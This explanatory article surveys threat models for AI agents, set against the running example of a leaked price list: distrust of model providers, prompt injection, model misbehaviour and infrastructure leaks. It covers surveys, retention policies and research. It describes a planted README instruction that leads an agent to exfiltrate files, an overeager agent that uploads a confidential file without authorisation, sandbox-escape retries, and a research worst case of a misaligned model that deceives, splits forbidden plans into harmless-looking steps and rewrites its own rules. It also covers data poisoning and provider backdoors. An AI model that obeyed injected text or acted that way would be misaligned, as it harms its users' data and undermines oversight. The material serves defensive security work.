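# Which party developers defend against when they build AI agents, and why they disagree

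## AI agents, threat models and the four parties

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and credentials so that it can take actions over several steps. A chatbot can answer a question about a piece of software, but an agent can also open the files, change them, run the tests and publish the result. This access also lets an agent do damage. Surveys find that practitioners (anyone who builds, deploys or secures AI agents for use, from a lone developer to a corporate security team) disagree about where that damage is most likely to come from. Some defend against the company that supplies the model, and others against outsiders who plant instructions in what the agent reads. Some distrust the model itself. Others worry more about open databases and stolen passwords, which were security problems long before language models.

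### What an agent consists of

On its own, a language model only produces text. A program called the harness turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness's work as a loop. The harness passes a request to the model and reads the reply. If the reply calls for an action, the harness performs it and reports the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. If the model replies that a file should be deleted, the file remains until the harness deletes it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) calls the same program "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools" and says that an agent system consists of this software and at least one generative model.

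The model usually runs on someone else's computers. A model provider is the company that trains or hosts the model and receives the text the agent sends to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's machine, but all prompts and model outputs cross the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains. Encryption protects them in transit but does not hide them from the provider, whose model has to process the text to answer. So when an agent reads a file to work on it, the provider normally receives the contents too.

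Tools are the actions the harness offers the model. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the common ones: web browsing, running code or shell commands, reading files and databases, and calling outside services such as mail, payments and cloud platforms. Many need credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program act with somebody's rights.

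The last component is the content the agent reads, such as web pages, documents and the output of its own tools. The harness adds this content to the model's context, the text from which the model composes its next reply, alongside the user's request. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that tool outputs typically enter the context without any explicit indication of how much to trust them.

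A software company gives its developers a coding agent. The agent can read and change the company's private repository, which contains source code and some internal documents. It has a key to the company's cloud account, it can fetch web pages, and its model runs at an outside provider. A developer asks it to repair a failing test. The harness sends the request to the model, which replies with a request for two files, and the harness reads them and sends their text. The next reply contains a request for a web page about the error message, which the harness also fetches. Then the model proposes a change and a command to run the test again. Within a few minutes, with the product working as intended, private code has gone to the provider, text written by strangers has reached the model, and the model's output has run as a command on a machine that holds a cloud key.

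### Threat models and trust boundaries

A threat model specifies what is to be protected, from whom, and what that party is assumed to be able to do. An older and narrower definition comes from *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. It defines a threat model as the capabilities that an attacker is assumed to have against a resource, and uses it both to identify the threats of concern and to rule others explicitly out of scope. Ruling threats out matters because nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, so a designer who tried to defend against every threat would never finish.

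The internet's threat model makes such an exclusion by assuming that the computers at both ends of a conversation have not been compromised and that the attacker controls almost everything in between. Rescorla and Korver acknowledge that an end can be compromised. They exclude this case because protecting against it is "extraordinarily difficult", though good design can limit the damage. If developers applied this assumption unchanged to the coding agent, the model provider would be out of scope, because it is one of the two ends.

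The adversary model is the part of a threat model that specifies which party is distrusted and which are trusted. Chu describes an adversary by position (outside the system, inside it with limited rights, or upstream in its supply chain), knowledge of the system, goal, and whether the attack is a single attempt or a long campaign. Chu also ranks the actors around an agent by how much trust they usually receive. Developers come first, followed by the operators who deploy the agent, then users, and finally the environment of web pages and tool outputs. Chu considers a defence unsound if it assumes that all of them are honest.

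Many adversary models consist only of habitual assumptions. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists some that designers should challenge, such as that cloud services are inherently trustworthy, that open-source components contain no malicious code, and that every authenticated user means well. It defines a trust boundary as a line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. The system may need to check or block data that crosses this line.

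An agent has many such lines. Joshi counts six kinds of input that enter the harness from outside its control: the model's replies, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work while nobody is watching. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also draws a boundary between the user and the agent, because an ambiguous request can cause harm without an attacker.

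Specialists disagree about whether the model itself should be trusted. Joshi places it outside the trusted base, along with everything it reads. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in the core whose compromise would undermine the whole system, yet they treat the model's output as code from an untrusted source. These positions are compatible in practice, because a builder can assume that nobody has tampered with the model and still check every command it produces. But they use "trusted" in different senses, so two practitioners who both say they do not trust the model may mean different things.

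### One missing file, four explanations

Suppose now that a confidential file from the company's repository, next year's price list, turns up outside the company.

Perhaps the price list leaked through the provider. A developer asked the agent to reformat it, the harness sent the text to the provider, and the provider stored a copy, which one of its employees later read and passed on. A defender who has this adversary in mind trusts the company's own machines but not the provider. The obvious first safeguard is zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering. Without such a term, providers commonly store them. OpenAI by default keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial users of Claude Code is also 30 days.

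Zero data retention has limits. OpenAI grants it only to customers it approves. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the company's newest models from the older form of the arrangement without Anthropic's express authorisation, though eligible customers can use them under a newer form. Anthropic may also keep content for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. Zero data retention is also a promise from the provider, which is the party under suspicion, so a defender who doubts the promise has to keep the file away from the provider altogether. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents a design that allows for this by treating the cloud-hosted model as a possible attacker and leaving classified content to an optional model on local hardware.

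In another version, the provider does nothing wrong and an outsider takes the file. The developer asks the agent to install a public software library. The library's README, the text file that introduces it, contains a sentence instructing AI agents to send any price lists they can find to a web address, and the agent does so. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider, called an injector, plants instructions in content an agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar case, in which a README leads a coding assistant to download and run a hostile program. They attribute the failure to trust in retrieved content combined with unchecked use of tools.

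A defender worried about the injector trusts the provider with the text and assumes the model has no aims of its own, but treats everything from outside as hostile. The coding agent has all three ingredients of what *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them blocks the attack. A coding agent can't easily do without private data or outside content, so the first safeguard is often egress control, a rule that limits where data can go from the agent's environment. If the agent can reach only a short list of approved addresses, an instruction to send the file elsewhere fails even when the model follows it.

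It is also possible that nobody planted anything. The developer asked the agent to get the new pricing page working by evening. An outside testing service could not read the price list, so the agent uploaded the file to a public file host, where the service could read it. This is model misbehaviour, meaning a harmful action by the model that nobody asked for, whatever its cause. The upload is an overeager action, in which the model pursues the user's goal beyond what the user authorised. A more alarming cause would be a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own against its user's or developer's intent.

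*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions that breach an operator's controls. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. This excludes prompt injections such as the README attack, but the upload could be covered if it broke the company's rules on a significant scale.

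Approval prompts and a sandbox are the natural first safeguards against the model itself. An approval prompt is a pause in which the harness asks a person to permit an action. Anthropic explains that Claude Code starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs commands. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Its network limits are a form of egress control. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the files it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

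A sandbox can also replace many approval prompts, since commands that cannot reach anything important need less supervision. Its design still depends on how far the builder trusts the model. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, while the built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox. Users can turn off this retry; otherwise, the permission settings determine whether a person has to approve it. The retry is convenient for someone who expects honest mistakes involving software that doesn't work inside the sandbox, but someone who expects a misaligned model would see it as a way for the model to get out.

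In the remaining version, the agent does nothing unusual. An administrator copied the repository to a cloud storage folder and left the folder open to the public, or a thief found the agent's cloud key and used it directly. This is an infrastructure leak, the exposure of data or credentials through ordinary faults such as an open database, a stolen key or a compromised software package. An agent adds new places where such faults can occur. Claude Code, for example, keeps session transcripts on the developer's machine in plain text for 30 days by default, and a stolen laptop could expose them. But the faults themselves are familiar, and NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* notes that some risks of agents, such as flaws in authentication, overlap with those of other software.

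The first safeguard against a leak is least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task requires. An agent with more access than that has excessive permissions. If an agent's key opens only one test server, a thief who steals the key can reach only that server. Developers who defend against leaks look hardest at the parts of a system that others trust. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking an agent's actions as they happen, treats the model, the user's input and all outside content as untrusted, but trusts the operating system, the network and the hardware. An open storage folder would be a failure in the parts that AARM trusts.

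The company may struggle to tell which version is true. If the agent sent the file, a log of its actions would show the upload, and a planted sentence in a README would point to an injector. A copy taken from the provider's servers would leave no trace in the company's own records. Causes can also combine, as when an injected instruction succeeds only because the agent's key gives it access to far more than its task requires.

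"Party" fits the infrastructure leak loosely, because an open folder has no intent and the administrator who left it open meant no harm. A thief who uses a stolen key does have intent, but the defender's remedy is mostly to correct the fault that let the thief in. The fourfold division also leaves out the user. A careless developer might tell the agent to post the price list in the wrong channel, and a disloyal one might tell it to send the file to a competitor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include insiders among their five classes of adversary, for error as well as misuse, and Anthropic has its own classification of threats. An outsider can also attack without being an injector, by hiding hostile code in a software package. The attack happens through the package's installation and can work without the model ever reading a planted instruction.

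## What practitioners say worries them most

The technical publisher and training company O'Reilly Media surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presents the results, and *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports the main figures. Forty-nine percent of respondents named data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and the same share named colleagues who trust unchecked AI output. About a quarter named phishing messages written with AI, and 11% named prompt injection.

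In a sample of 209, 49% is about 102 people and 11% is about 23. If O'Reilly had chosen those people at random, the margins of error would be roughly seven and four percentage points, so chance could not explain such a wide gap.

O'Reilly also reported that respondents worried most about AI agents with excessive permissions or no obvious owner, and next about poor monitoring. When an agent has no owner, nobody is responsible for checking what it can access or switching it off once its job is done. Loukides, whom Markovic cites, adds that today's login and access systems rely on an identity staying stable over time. That condition fails when one agent hands part of its work to other agents and models.

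Loukides considers the 11% for prompt injection too low and cites research that found instructions for AI systems hidden in about 1% of résumés. This appears to be the study of 200,000 people's résumés that Nordqvist (2026) describes in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*. At that rate, an agent that screens a few hundred applications will probably encounter one or two with hidden instructions. The study is good evidence that people attempt prompt injection in hiring, but the 1% figure doesn't measure how often they succeed. A job applicant who wants an interview is also a less serious threat than a thief who wants a price list.

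Specialists who rank risks put prompt injection much higher. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious software security risks, again placed it first in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a ranking of dangers and a poll of worries may measure different things. How much people worry about an attack also doesn't depend only on how often they encounter it. In O'Reilly's survey, 55% of respondents had encountered AI-written phishing in the past year, more than any other attack, yet only a quarter counted it among their top concerns. Loukides suspects that familiarity explains this, since employees receive phishing training and filters catch many of the messages.

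### Other samples, other questions

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access rights, commissioned a survey of 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 83% cited data leakage or exfiltration as a concern about AI agents, and 80% cited over-privileged access, or excessive permissions, a difference of four or five people. Prompt injection appears further down the list, after unauthorised agent actions, AI integrations that bypass oversight, and the uncontrolled spread of credentials.

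Okta has a commercial interest in the answer, which may be a reason to discount its 80% figure. Its article promotes Cross App Access, a protocol that lets companies approve, limit and revoke an agent's access, and reports that 95% of respondents said it would improve their confidence in deploying AI. But the concern doesn't seem to be just a product of Okta's marketing, because excessive permissions were also the top worry about agents in the survey by O'Reilly, which is a publisher and not an access-management company.

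The gap between O'Reilly's 49% and Okta's 83% means very little, because O'Reilly's figure counts people who put leakage through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, while Okta's counts everyone who cited leakage by agents as a concern at all. The order of answers within each survey is more informative than the percentages, but even the order changes with the question. The security company Bitdefender asked more than 1,200 professionals in six countries about AI-driven threats. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that malware that uses AI to keep rewriting itself came first, at 55.9%, followed by leaks of sensitive data into public language models, at 53.5%.

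The consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders, who felt least ready for attacks on AI systems. Markovic's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) puts botnets (networks of hijacked computers), adversarial attacks and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) at the top of the list. A leader can feel unready for an attack without thinking it likely, so PwC's list does not refute O'Reilly's.

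### What "data leakage" leaves out

The most popular answer in these surveys, "data leakage", is an outcome, not a party. If next year's price list turns up outside the company, data has leaked whichever of the four explanations is true, so a respondent with any of them in mind could reasonably choose that answer. "Prompt injection" is a method of attack, and "excessive permissions" is a condition that makes many attacks worse. Someone who expects a planted instruction to make an agent with too much access send a file out could choose all three.

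Some of the people who chose leakage in O'Reilly's survey may have had injected instructions in mind, and others were probably thinking of their colleagues. The result, 49% against 11%, therefore doesn't show that practitioners fear the model provider about four times as often as they fear the injector. Markovic reads the result as a worry about employees who paste company data into AI tools. The survey gives that reading some support, since over half of the respondents said co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into tools the company had not approved.

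Loukides attributes part of this worry to distrust of the provider. Most providers promise business customers that they won't train models on the customers' prompts or attached documents. Loukides, who wrote that "security professionals are paid to be cynical," doubts that customers can rely on these terms, because some model makers have gone as far as buying struggling startups for their data.

The two readings call for different remedies. Among O'Reilly's respondents, 17% of those at companies with a comprehensive policy on AI use said the use of unapproved tools was widespread, compared with 35% of those at companies with a basic policy. The policy may not have caused the difference, since careful companies probably take other precautions too. Still, a clear list of approved tools is a plausible defence against careless colleagues, though it gives no protection against an approved provider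 that breaks its promise.

Bitdefender's survey comes closer to measuring distrust of suppliers. SC Media reports that 76.1% of respondents would consider switching vendors over concerns about data sovereignty, meaning control over which country's laws apply to their data. This does not show that respondents see model providers as adversaries, because the vendors may not be model providers, and a customer may trust a company but worry about what its government can demand.

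Answer options also overlap. Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 61% of security leaders were most concerned about exposure of sensitive data, 56% about data security and policy violations, and 51% about misuse or abuse of AI tools. An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot against company rules fits all three categories. Surveys also leave out some concerns. The eight that Okta names include neither the model provider nor a misaligned model. The closest option for a respondent worried about misalignment was "unauthorized agent actions", which could also describe an overeager agent or one that obeyed an injector.

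O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which appears to be the form used for the September survey, begins with the question "Are you involved with cybersecurity as part of your job?" The head of a security department could answer yes, and so could a developer who occasionally updates passwords. The web form is also voluntary, so the people who fill it in may care more about AI security than their colleagues do. The margins of error calculated above do not account for this.

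The AI security company Lakera is more open about such limits than most survey publishers. In its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report*, it warns that the results are unweighted, or not adjusted to match the wider profession, and that small percentage differences indicate a direction at most. By that standard, the gap of four or five people between leakage and permissions in Okta's survey is too small to settle which ranks higher. The low position of prompt injection in both O'Reilly's and Okta's results deserves more weight.

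### Executives and staff

Practitioners also disagree about how well their companies are defended, with top executives more confident than staff. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 1,878 IT and IT security practitioners worldwide for the software company OpenText and published the results in *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026). It asked whether their organisations had tools or processes to respond to prompt injection and to tool misuse that leaks data. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65% of top executives said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians.

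Executives were also more hopeful than staff (56% against 40%) that future AI systems would be able to reason and decide for themselves in ways that avoid misuse. This bears on the adversary model, because someone who expects models to recognise and avoid misuse will see less need to build defences around them.

The 30-point gap does not show which group is right. Staff may know that a process exists only on paper, or executives may know of a contract or response team that most technicians have never had to use. The question also combined two problems, so a company prepared for tool misuse but not for prompt injection could not answer accurately. Still, other surveys found a similar pattern. The security company Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the United Kingdom and the United States. Its announcement, carried by CyberNewswire (2026), reports that 29% of senior American respondents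 thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. In the United Kingdom the figures were 18% and 11%. The training organisation SANS (2026) found that half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, while practitioners disagreed.

Leaders can also worry about a danger in general but believe their own company is safe from it. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. Since 80% of Okta's respondents cited over-privileged access, this suggests that many decision-makers regard excessive permissions as a serious problem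 at other companies. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose. Stated worries may not predict spending either. In *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) found that security professionals most often protect AI with general-purpose tools they already own.

### The same split among researchers

Researchers were arguing over realistic threat models in AI security before the current generation of agents. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with the way 271 industrial practitioners used AI. All six threat models applied in practice, but research papers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers frequently lack. That dispute was mainly about what an attacker can know and do, but with agents, researchers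 also disagree about who the attacker is.

Security papers are useful here because researchers usually have to state whom they trust, while survey respondents never do. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) study how harnesses assemble the text they send to a model. They consider one attacker who controls outside content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and another who publishes a component that users install, such as a tool or plugin. They assume that "agent users, agent vendors, and LLM providers are not malicious" and that the operating system of the user's machine is secure and up to date. They describe these assumptions as consistent with earlier work, so the assumptions probably reflect a convention of this line of research more than a judgement about any particular provider.

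Goel (2026), writing from Microsoft in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, identifies a different fundamental problem: owners give agents more authority than their tasks require. The paper's threat model assumes that agents are "benign but fallible". They try to follow their training and instructions, but they can misread a request, make a mistake or be influenced by hostile text. The model also assumes that outsiders can feed agents misleading inputs, and that the underlying cloud machines and services work as designed.

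Goel's experiment reflects that choice. Goel ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with five tools and no safeguards, through four scenarios ten times each, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent acted beyond the scope of its task. In one scenario, the agent used a general command line in 40% of the runs, although simple file tools would have sufficed. When files in a repository contained planted instructions, 90% of the runs were unsafe. In the two scenarios that exposed secrets through the agent's environment or through automated scripts, every run was unsafe. Ten runs per scenario is a small number. Goel's measure counts an agent's own overreach and an outsider's successful attack as the same failure, which makes sense if the authority available to the agent is what needs fixing. A researcher studying which party causes more harm would have to separate them.

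In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the model as "the ultimate adversary". They assume that it is either fully under an attacker's control or misaligned from the start. They also assume that it knows every rule that limits its actions, can deceive, can divide a forbidden plan into steps that each look harmless, and may try to rewrite the rules. They rely on a small, isolated program that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before anything happens, and they assume that the model can't bypass or alter this program. They take this approach because they expect models to outgrow human oversight. Their adversary is a worst case assumed for design purposes, not evidence that today's models behave this way. Because it could be a hijacked model, it also includes some of the threats that Li and colleagues attribute to outsiders.

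These assumptions lead to different judgments about the missing price list. All three papers treat a README instruction to send out the file as a threat. If the agent uploads the file unprompted to finish its task sooner, there is no attacker for Li and colleagues to study, but Goel would see a fallible agent with too much access, and Wu and colleagues would want their checker to block the upload. If the provider keeps a copy and an employee passes it on, Li and colleagues' assumptions exclude the party responsible. Goel's narrower permissions would help only if they kept the agent from reading the file. Wu and colleagues' checker would miss the copying because it examines the agent's actions, and the provider can copy text it has received without any further action by the agent. Preventing this leak requires a design such as the one in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, which keeps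 classified files away from the cloud-hosted model.

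## The case for defending against the model provider

Once the harness has sent a file to a model hosted on the provider's computers, permission settings, sandboxes and action logs can't control what happens to it. Eric Rescorla co-wrote the 2003 guide that left compromised end computers out of the internet's threat model, but he treats the model provider as a serious risk. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that using an AI model means "placing an enormous amount of trust in the model provider".

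People who want to defend against the provider worry about confidentiality, integrity and dependence. The provider might keep, use or reveal what it receives. It also supplies the replies that the agent turns into actions, and it could make them harmful. Finally, it can change its terms or withdraw a model that a customer's product relies on. A company whose code is already public has little to lose on confidentiality, but a backdoor introduced through the model's replies would hurt it as much as any other company.

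### Confidentiality

*Same model, three sets of rules*, a guide to providers' privacy terms by the software vendor Axoflow, explains that methods for computing on encrypted text are far too slow to run a leading model. A hosted model therefore has to work on readable text, and customers of a standard service can't check a provider's promise that nobody looks at their prompts.

Model providers make similar promises to business customers about training on their data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API, which other programs use to call its models, unless the customer opts in. According to Axoflow, Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit such training, and Google excludes its paid developer services from it. But Anthropic and OpenAI both train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and human reviewers may read what people submit to Google's free AI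 Studio. Anthropic adopted its current default in late 2025, and it also covers Claude Code on a personal account. An engineer who opens an employer's repository with a personal subscription could therefore contribute private code to training, even if the employer's own contract rules that out.

A provider that doesn't train on a developer's text can still keep it for 30 days. Zero data retention has gaps even for customers who have it. OpenAI doesn't offer it for its dedicated agents interface, which keeps the data an agent needs for its task until someone deletes it. A developer who runs the harness locally can use other OpenAI interfaces that qualify for zero data retention. But if the agent passes text to a tool on a third party's server, that party's retention policy applies.

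A court can also override a retention policy. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would normally have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty to save new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved, apart from data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Axoflow adds that a magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and that the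 district judge upheld this order in January 2026.

The preservation order did not affect API customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI does store ChatGPT Enterprise customers' conversations, for as long as their administrators choose, and these were exempt only because the judge excluded them. Walsh therefore went too far in *AI Coding Agents* by telling developers who relied on "zero retention" settings that their data was not safe, though the warning was fair for people who had only switched off chat history or training.

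Some companies worry about providers using their data for purposes other than training. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that some executives expect their methods to leak to competitors, or the AI companies to build competing products. Many data security experts told Forlini that a provider might learn how its customers operate without training directly on their data. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says that customers pay for AI twice, "once with money" and again with the knowledge they reveal to make it useful. Nadella has a commercial reason to say so. Microsoft rents out the cloud computers on which businesses can run their own models, as Landymore (2026) points out in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out*.

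### Integrity

A dishonest provider could send harmful replies as well as read what customers send. Rescorla notes that it could write such a reply itself, without involving the model, and that it could change the service at will and single out particular users. With an agent, the reply may be a command. In the running example, the provider could send the software company a command that copies the cloud key to an outside address while serving every other customer normally, so tests by those customers would find nothing wrong. Rescorla concludes that such a provider could do anything an attacker could do with the agent's privileges.

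Harmful behaviour could also be in the model's weights. Experiments on data poisoning suggest that training is predictable enough for someone to plant a specific behaviour in a model. Rescorla cites work by Souly and colleagues in which 250 poisoned examples were enough for a successful attack, and work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could cheaply poison material on the live web. Both attacks involve an outsider getting material into someone else's training data. A provider chooses its own training data, so it would have an easier job. The experiments establish that planting behaviour is feasible, but they are not evidence that a provider has done it to its customers.

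Some providers are known to have shaped answers for reasons their users didn't choose. Rescorla mentions Chinese models that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a period when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Musk effusively. Users noticed these quickly. A rare flaw in generated code would be much harder to notice, and nobody can find it by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model.

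#### A cheap coding service as cover

A hostile state might gain this kind of control by selling a cheap coding service. The argument is that today's AI companies are losing money, and their investors will eventually want a return. Advertising won't provide one, because nobody is watching the screen while an agent works. So prices will rise, and cheaper services will attract customers. Governments subsidise industries they consider strategic, as European governments did with Airbus, and some will subsidise AI. A hostile government could then set up a shell company in the customers' country, undercut its competitors and keep technical control of the service. Once customers' code passed through its servers, the government could copy the code or add backdoors, which are hidden ways into the finished software.

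Evidence already supports the claim that price sways buyers, whether or not American services become more expensive. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, an article for Engadget, reports that US companies are increasingly turning to Chinese models to cut costs. But these companies can generally find out where the models come from. Several leading Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run them. A customer who does that can get the low price without sending any code to the developer.

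Subsidies are likely too, but a subsidy alone is weak evidence of intent. Airbus was subsidised, and the airlines that bought from it got ordinary aeroplanes. The step about hidden ownership is the weakest, because it rests on analogies with other industries and with social media rather than on a known case of a state secretly controlling a coding service. Such a service would need chips, staff and a competitive model, and an unexplained low price would probably attract questions. State control would be easier to hide in a smaller service that resells access to somebody else's model.

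The final step of the argument, that someone who controls an AI company could use it for spying and sabotage, is technically sound. An attacker planted a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, without that kind of control. Someone who controlled an AI coding service would have an advantage, because the service writes code for many customers at once, and people often review that code only superficially.

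The argument also makes it hard to name a safe supplier. An American company may have investors whose backers are unknown, and a European customer may not trust the US government. The argument therefore supports checking generated code better than it supports predictions about a particular service.

#### Governments that distrust a provider

The US government has acted on fears about providers in two very different cases. In one, the Department of Homeland Security announced in October 2026 that civilian agencies were banned from using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reports that agencies may no longer buy DeepSeek's products or outside services built with them, and must remove any they already have. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the government cited servers in China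 and the potential for China to obtain sensitive data. China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and said national security was a pretext. The stated danger applies much less to a copy of the model that an agency runs on its own isolated machines.

The other case involves an American company, Anthropic, whose contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

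A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing permitted national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is almost exactly the integrity fear, but the court was judging whether the fear was reasonable. In the quoted ruling, the majority does not say that Anthropic had manipulated anything. A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled on a parallel designation under a different rule, finding no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

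### Dependence

The Pentagon's decision also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. Contractors whose agents ran on Claude could no longer use them for defence work. Nadella, quoted by Landymore, advises keeping the harness and the agent's stored context separate from the model because "any one model can go away".

A provider can also change the terms of a model that stays available. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. Forlini quotes an adviser who described an "almost allergic reaction" from many of the companies they advise.

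Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement by early September. It promised a new system that would let customers hold the retained data themselves. In late November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In the meantime, eligible customers could have zero data retention for internal business applications, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this option as temporary and says the company may modify or withdraw it.

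OpenAI used the dispute to promote its own zero-retention offer, but it reserves similar powers. It can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers if it first notifies them in writing. Under one alternative, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff review only if the law requires it. Under another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that automated systems flag. A company that builds a product on zero data retention should therefore have a plan in case its preferred model becomes ineligible.

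### Safeguards against the provider

Under zero data retention, providers still run automated safety checks and make some exceptions. OpenAI, for example, keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an addition meant to address the conflict between zero retention and safety monitoring. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests, while the content stays in storage the customer controls. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive a limited signal about the type of activity but not the text. In another version, OpenAI stores the content and the customer controls the encryption keys. Both versions limit only who can read the stored copy.

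Redaction keeps the most sensitive data from reaching the provider. A filter between the harness and the provider looks for passwords, names or account numbers and replaces each with a placeholder. The model works on the altered text, and the filter puts the original values back into the reply. Redaction works well when the task doesn't depend on the missing details. An agent can fix a login page without knowing a real password, but it can't check next year's discounts if the filter has removed the prices.

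Agents make redaction harder because they choose what to read. A person can check ten lines before pasting them into a chatbot, but an agent may open dozens of files in a few minutes. According to Walsh, the security company IronCore lets its engineers give a hosted agent an entire repository only if the code is already public. For private code, they may send small snippets with specific questions, and they must block the agent from files that usually hold passwords and keys. A company tool detects whether the code is open source and reminds the engineer to use IronCore's own models if it isn't.

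Self-hosted models remove the outside provider from each request. The company downloads open weights, runs them on a server it controls and points the agent's harness to that server. Prompts then stay inside the company unless the server or the agent's tools send them elsewhere. Self-hosting also reduces dependence on the provider, because nobody can withdraw the downloaded copy or change it without the company's knowledge.

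Hosting your own model costs money and means giving up some capability. Rescorla writes that the most capable models are all closed, and that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind. IronCore's mid-size models handle "quite a few tasks, but not all". Rob Gregory, the security chief of the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies that host their own models are "trading control for responsibility", since they have to maintain and secure the system themselves. Some open models are also easier to fool with prompt injection.

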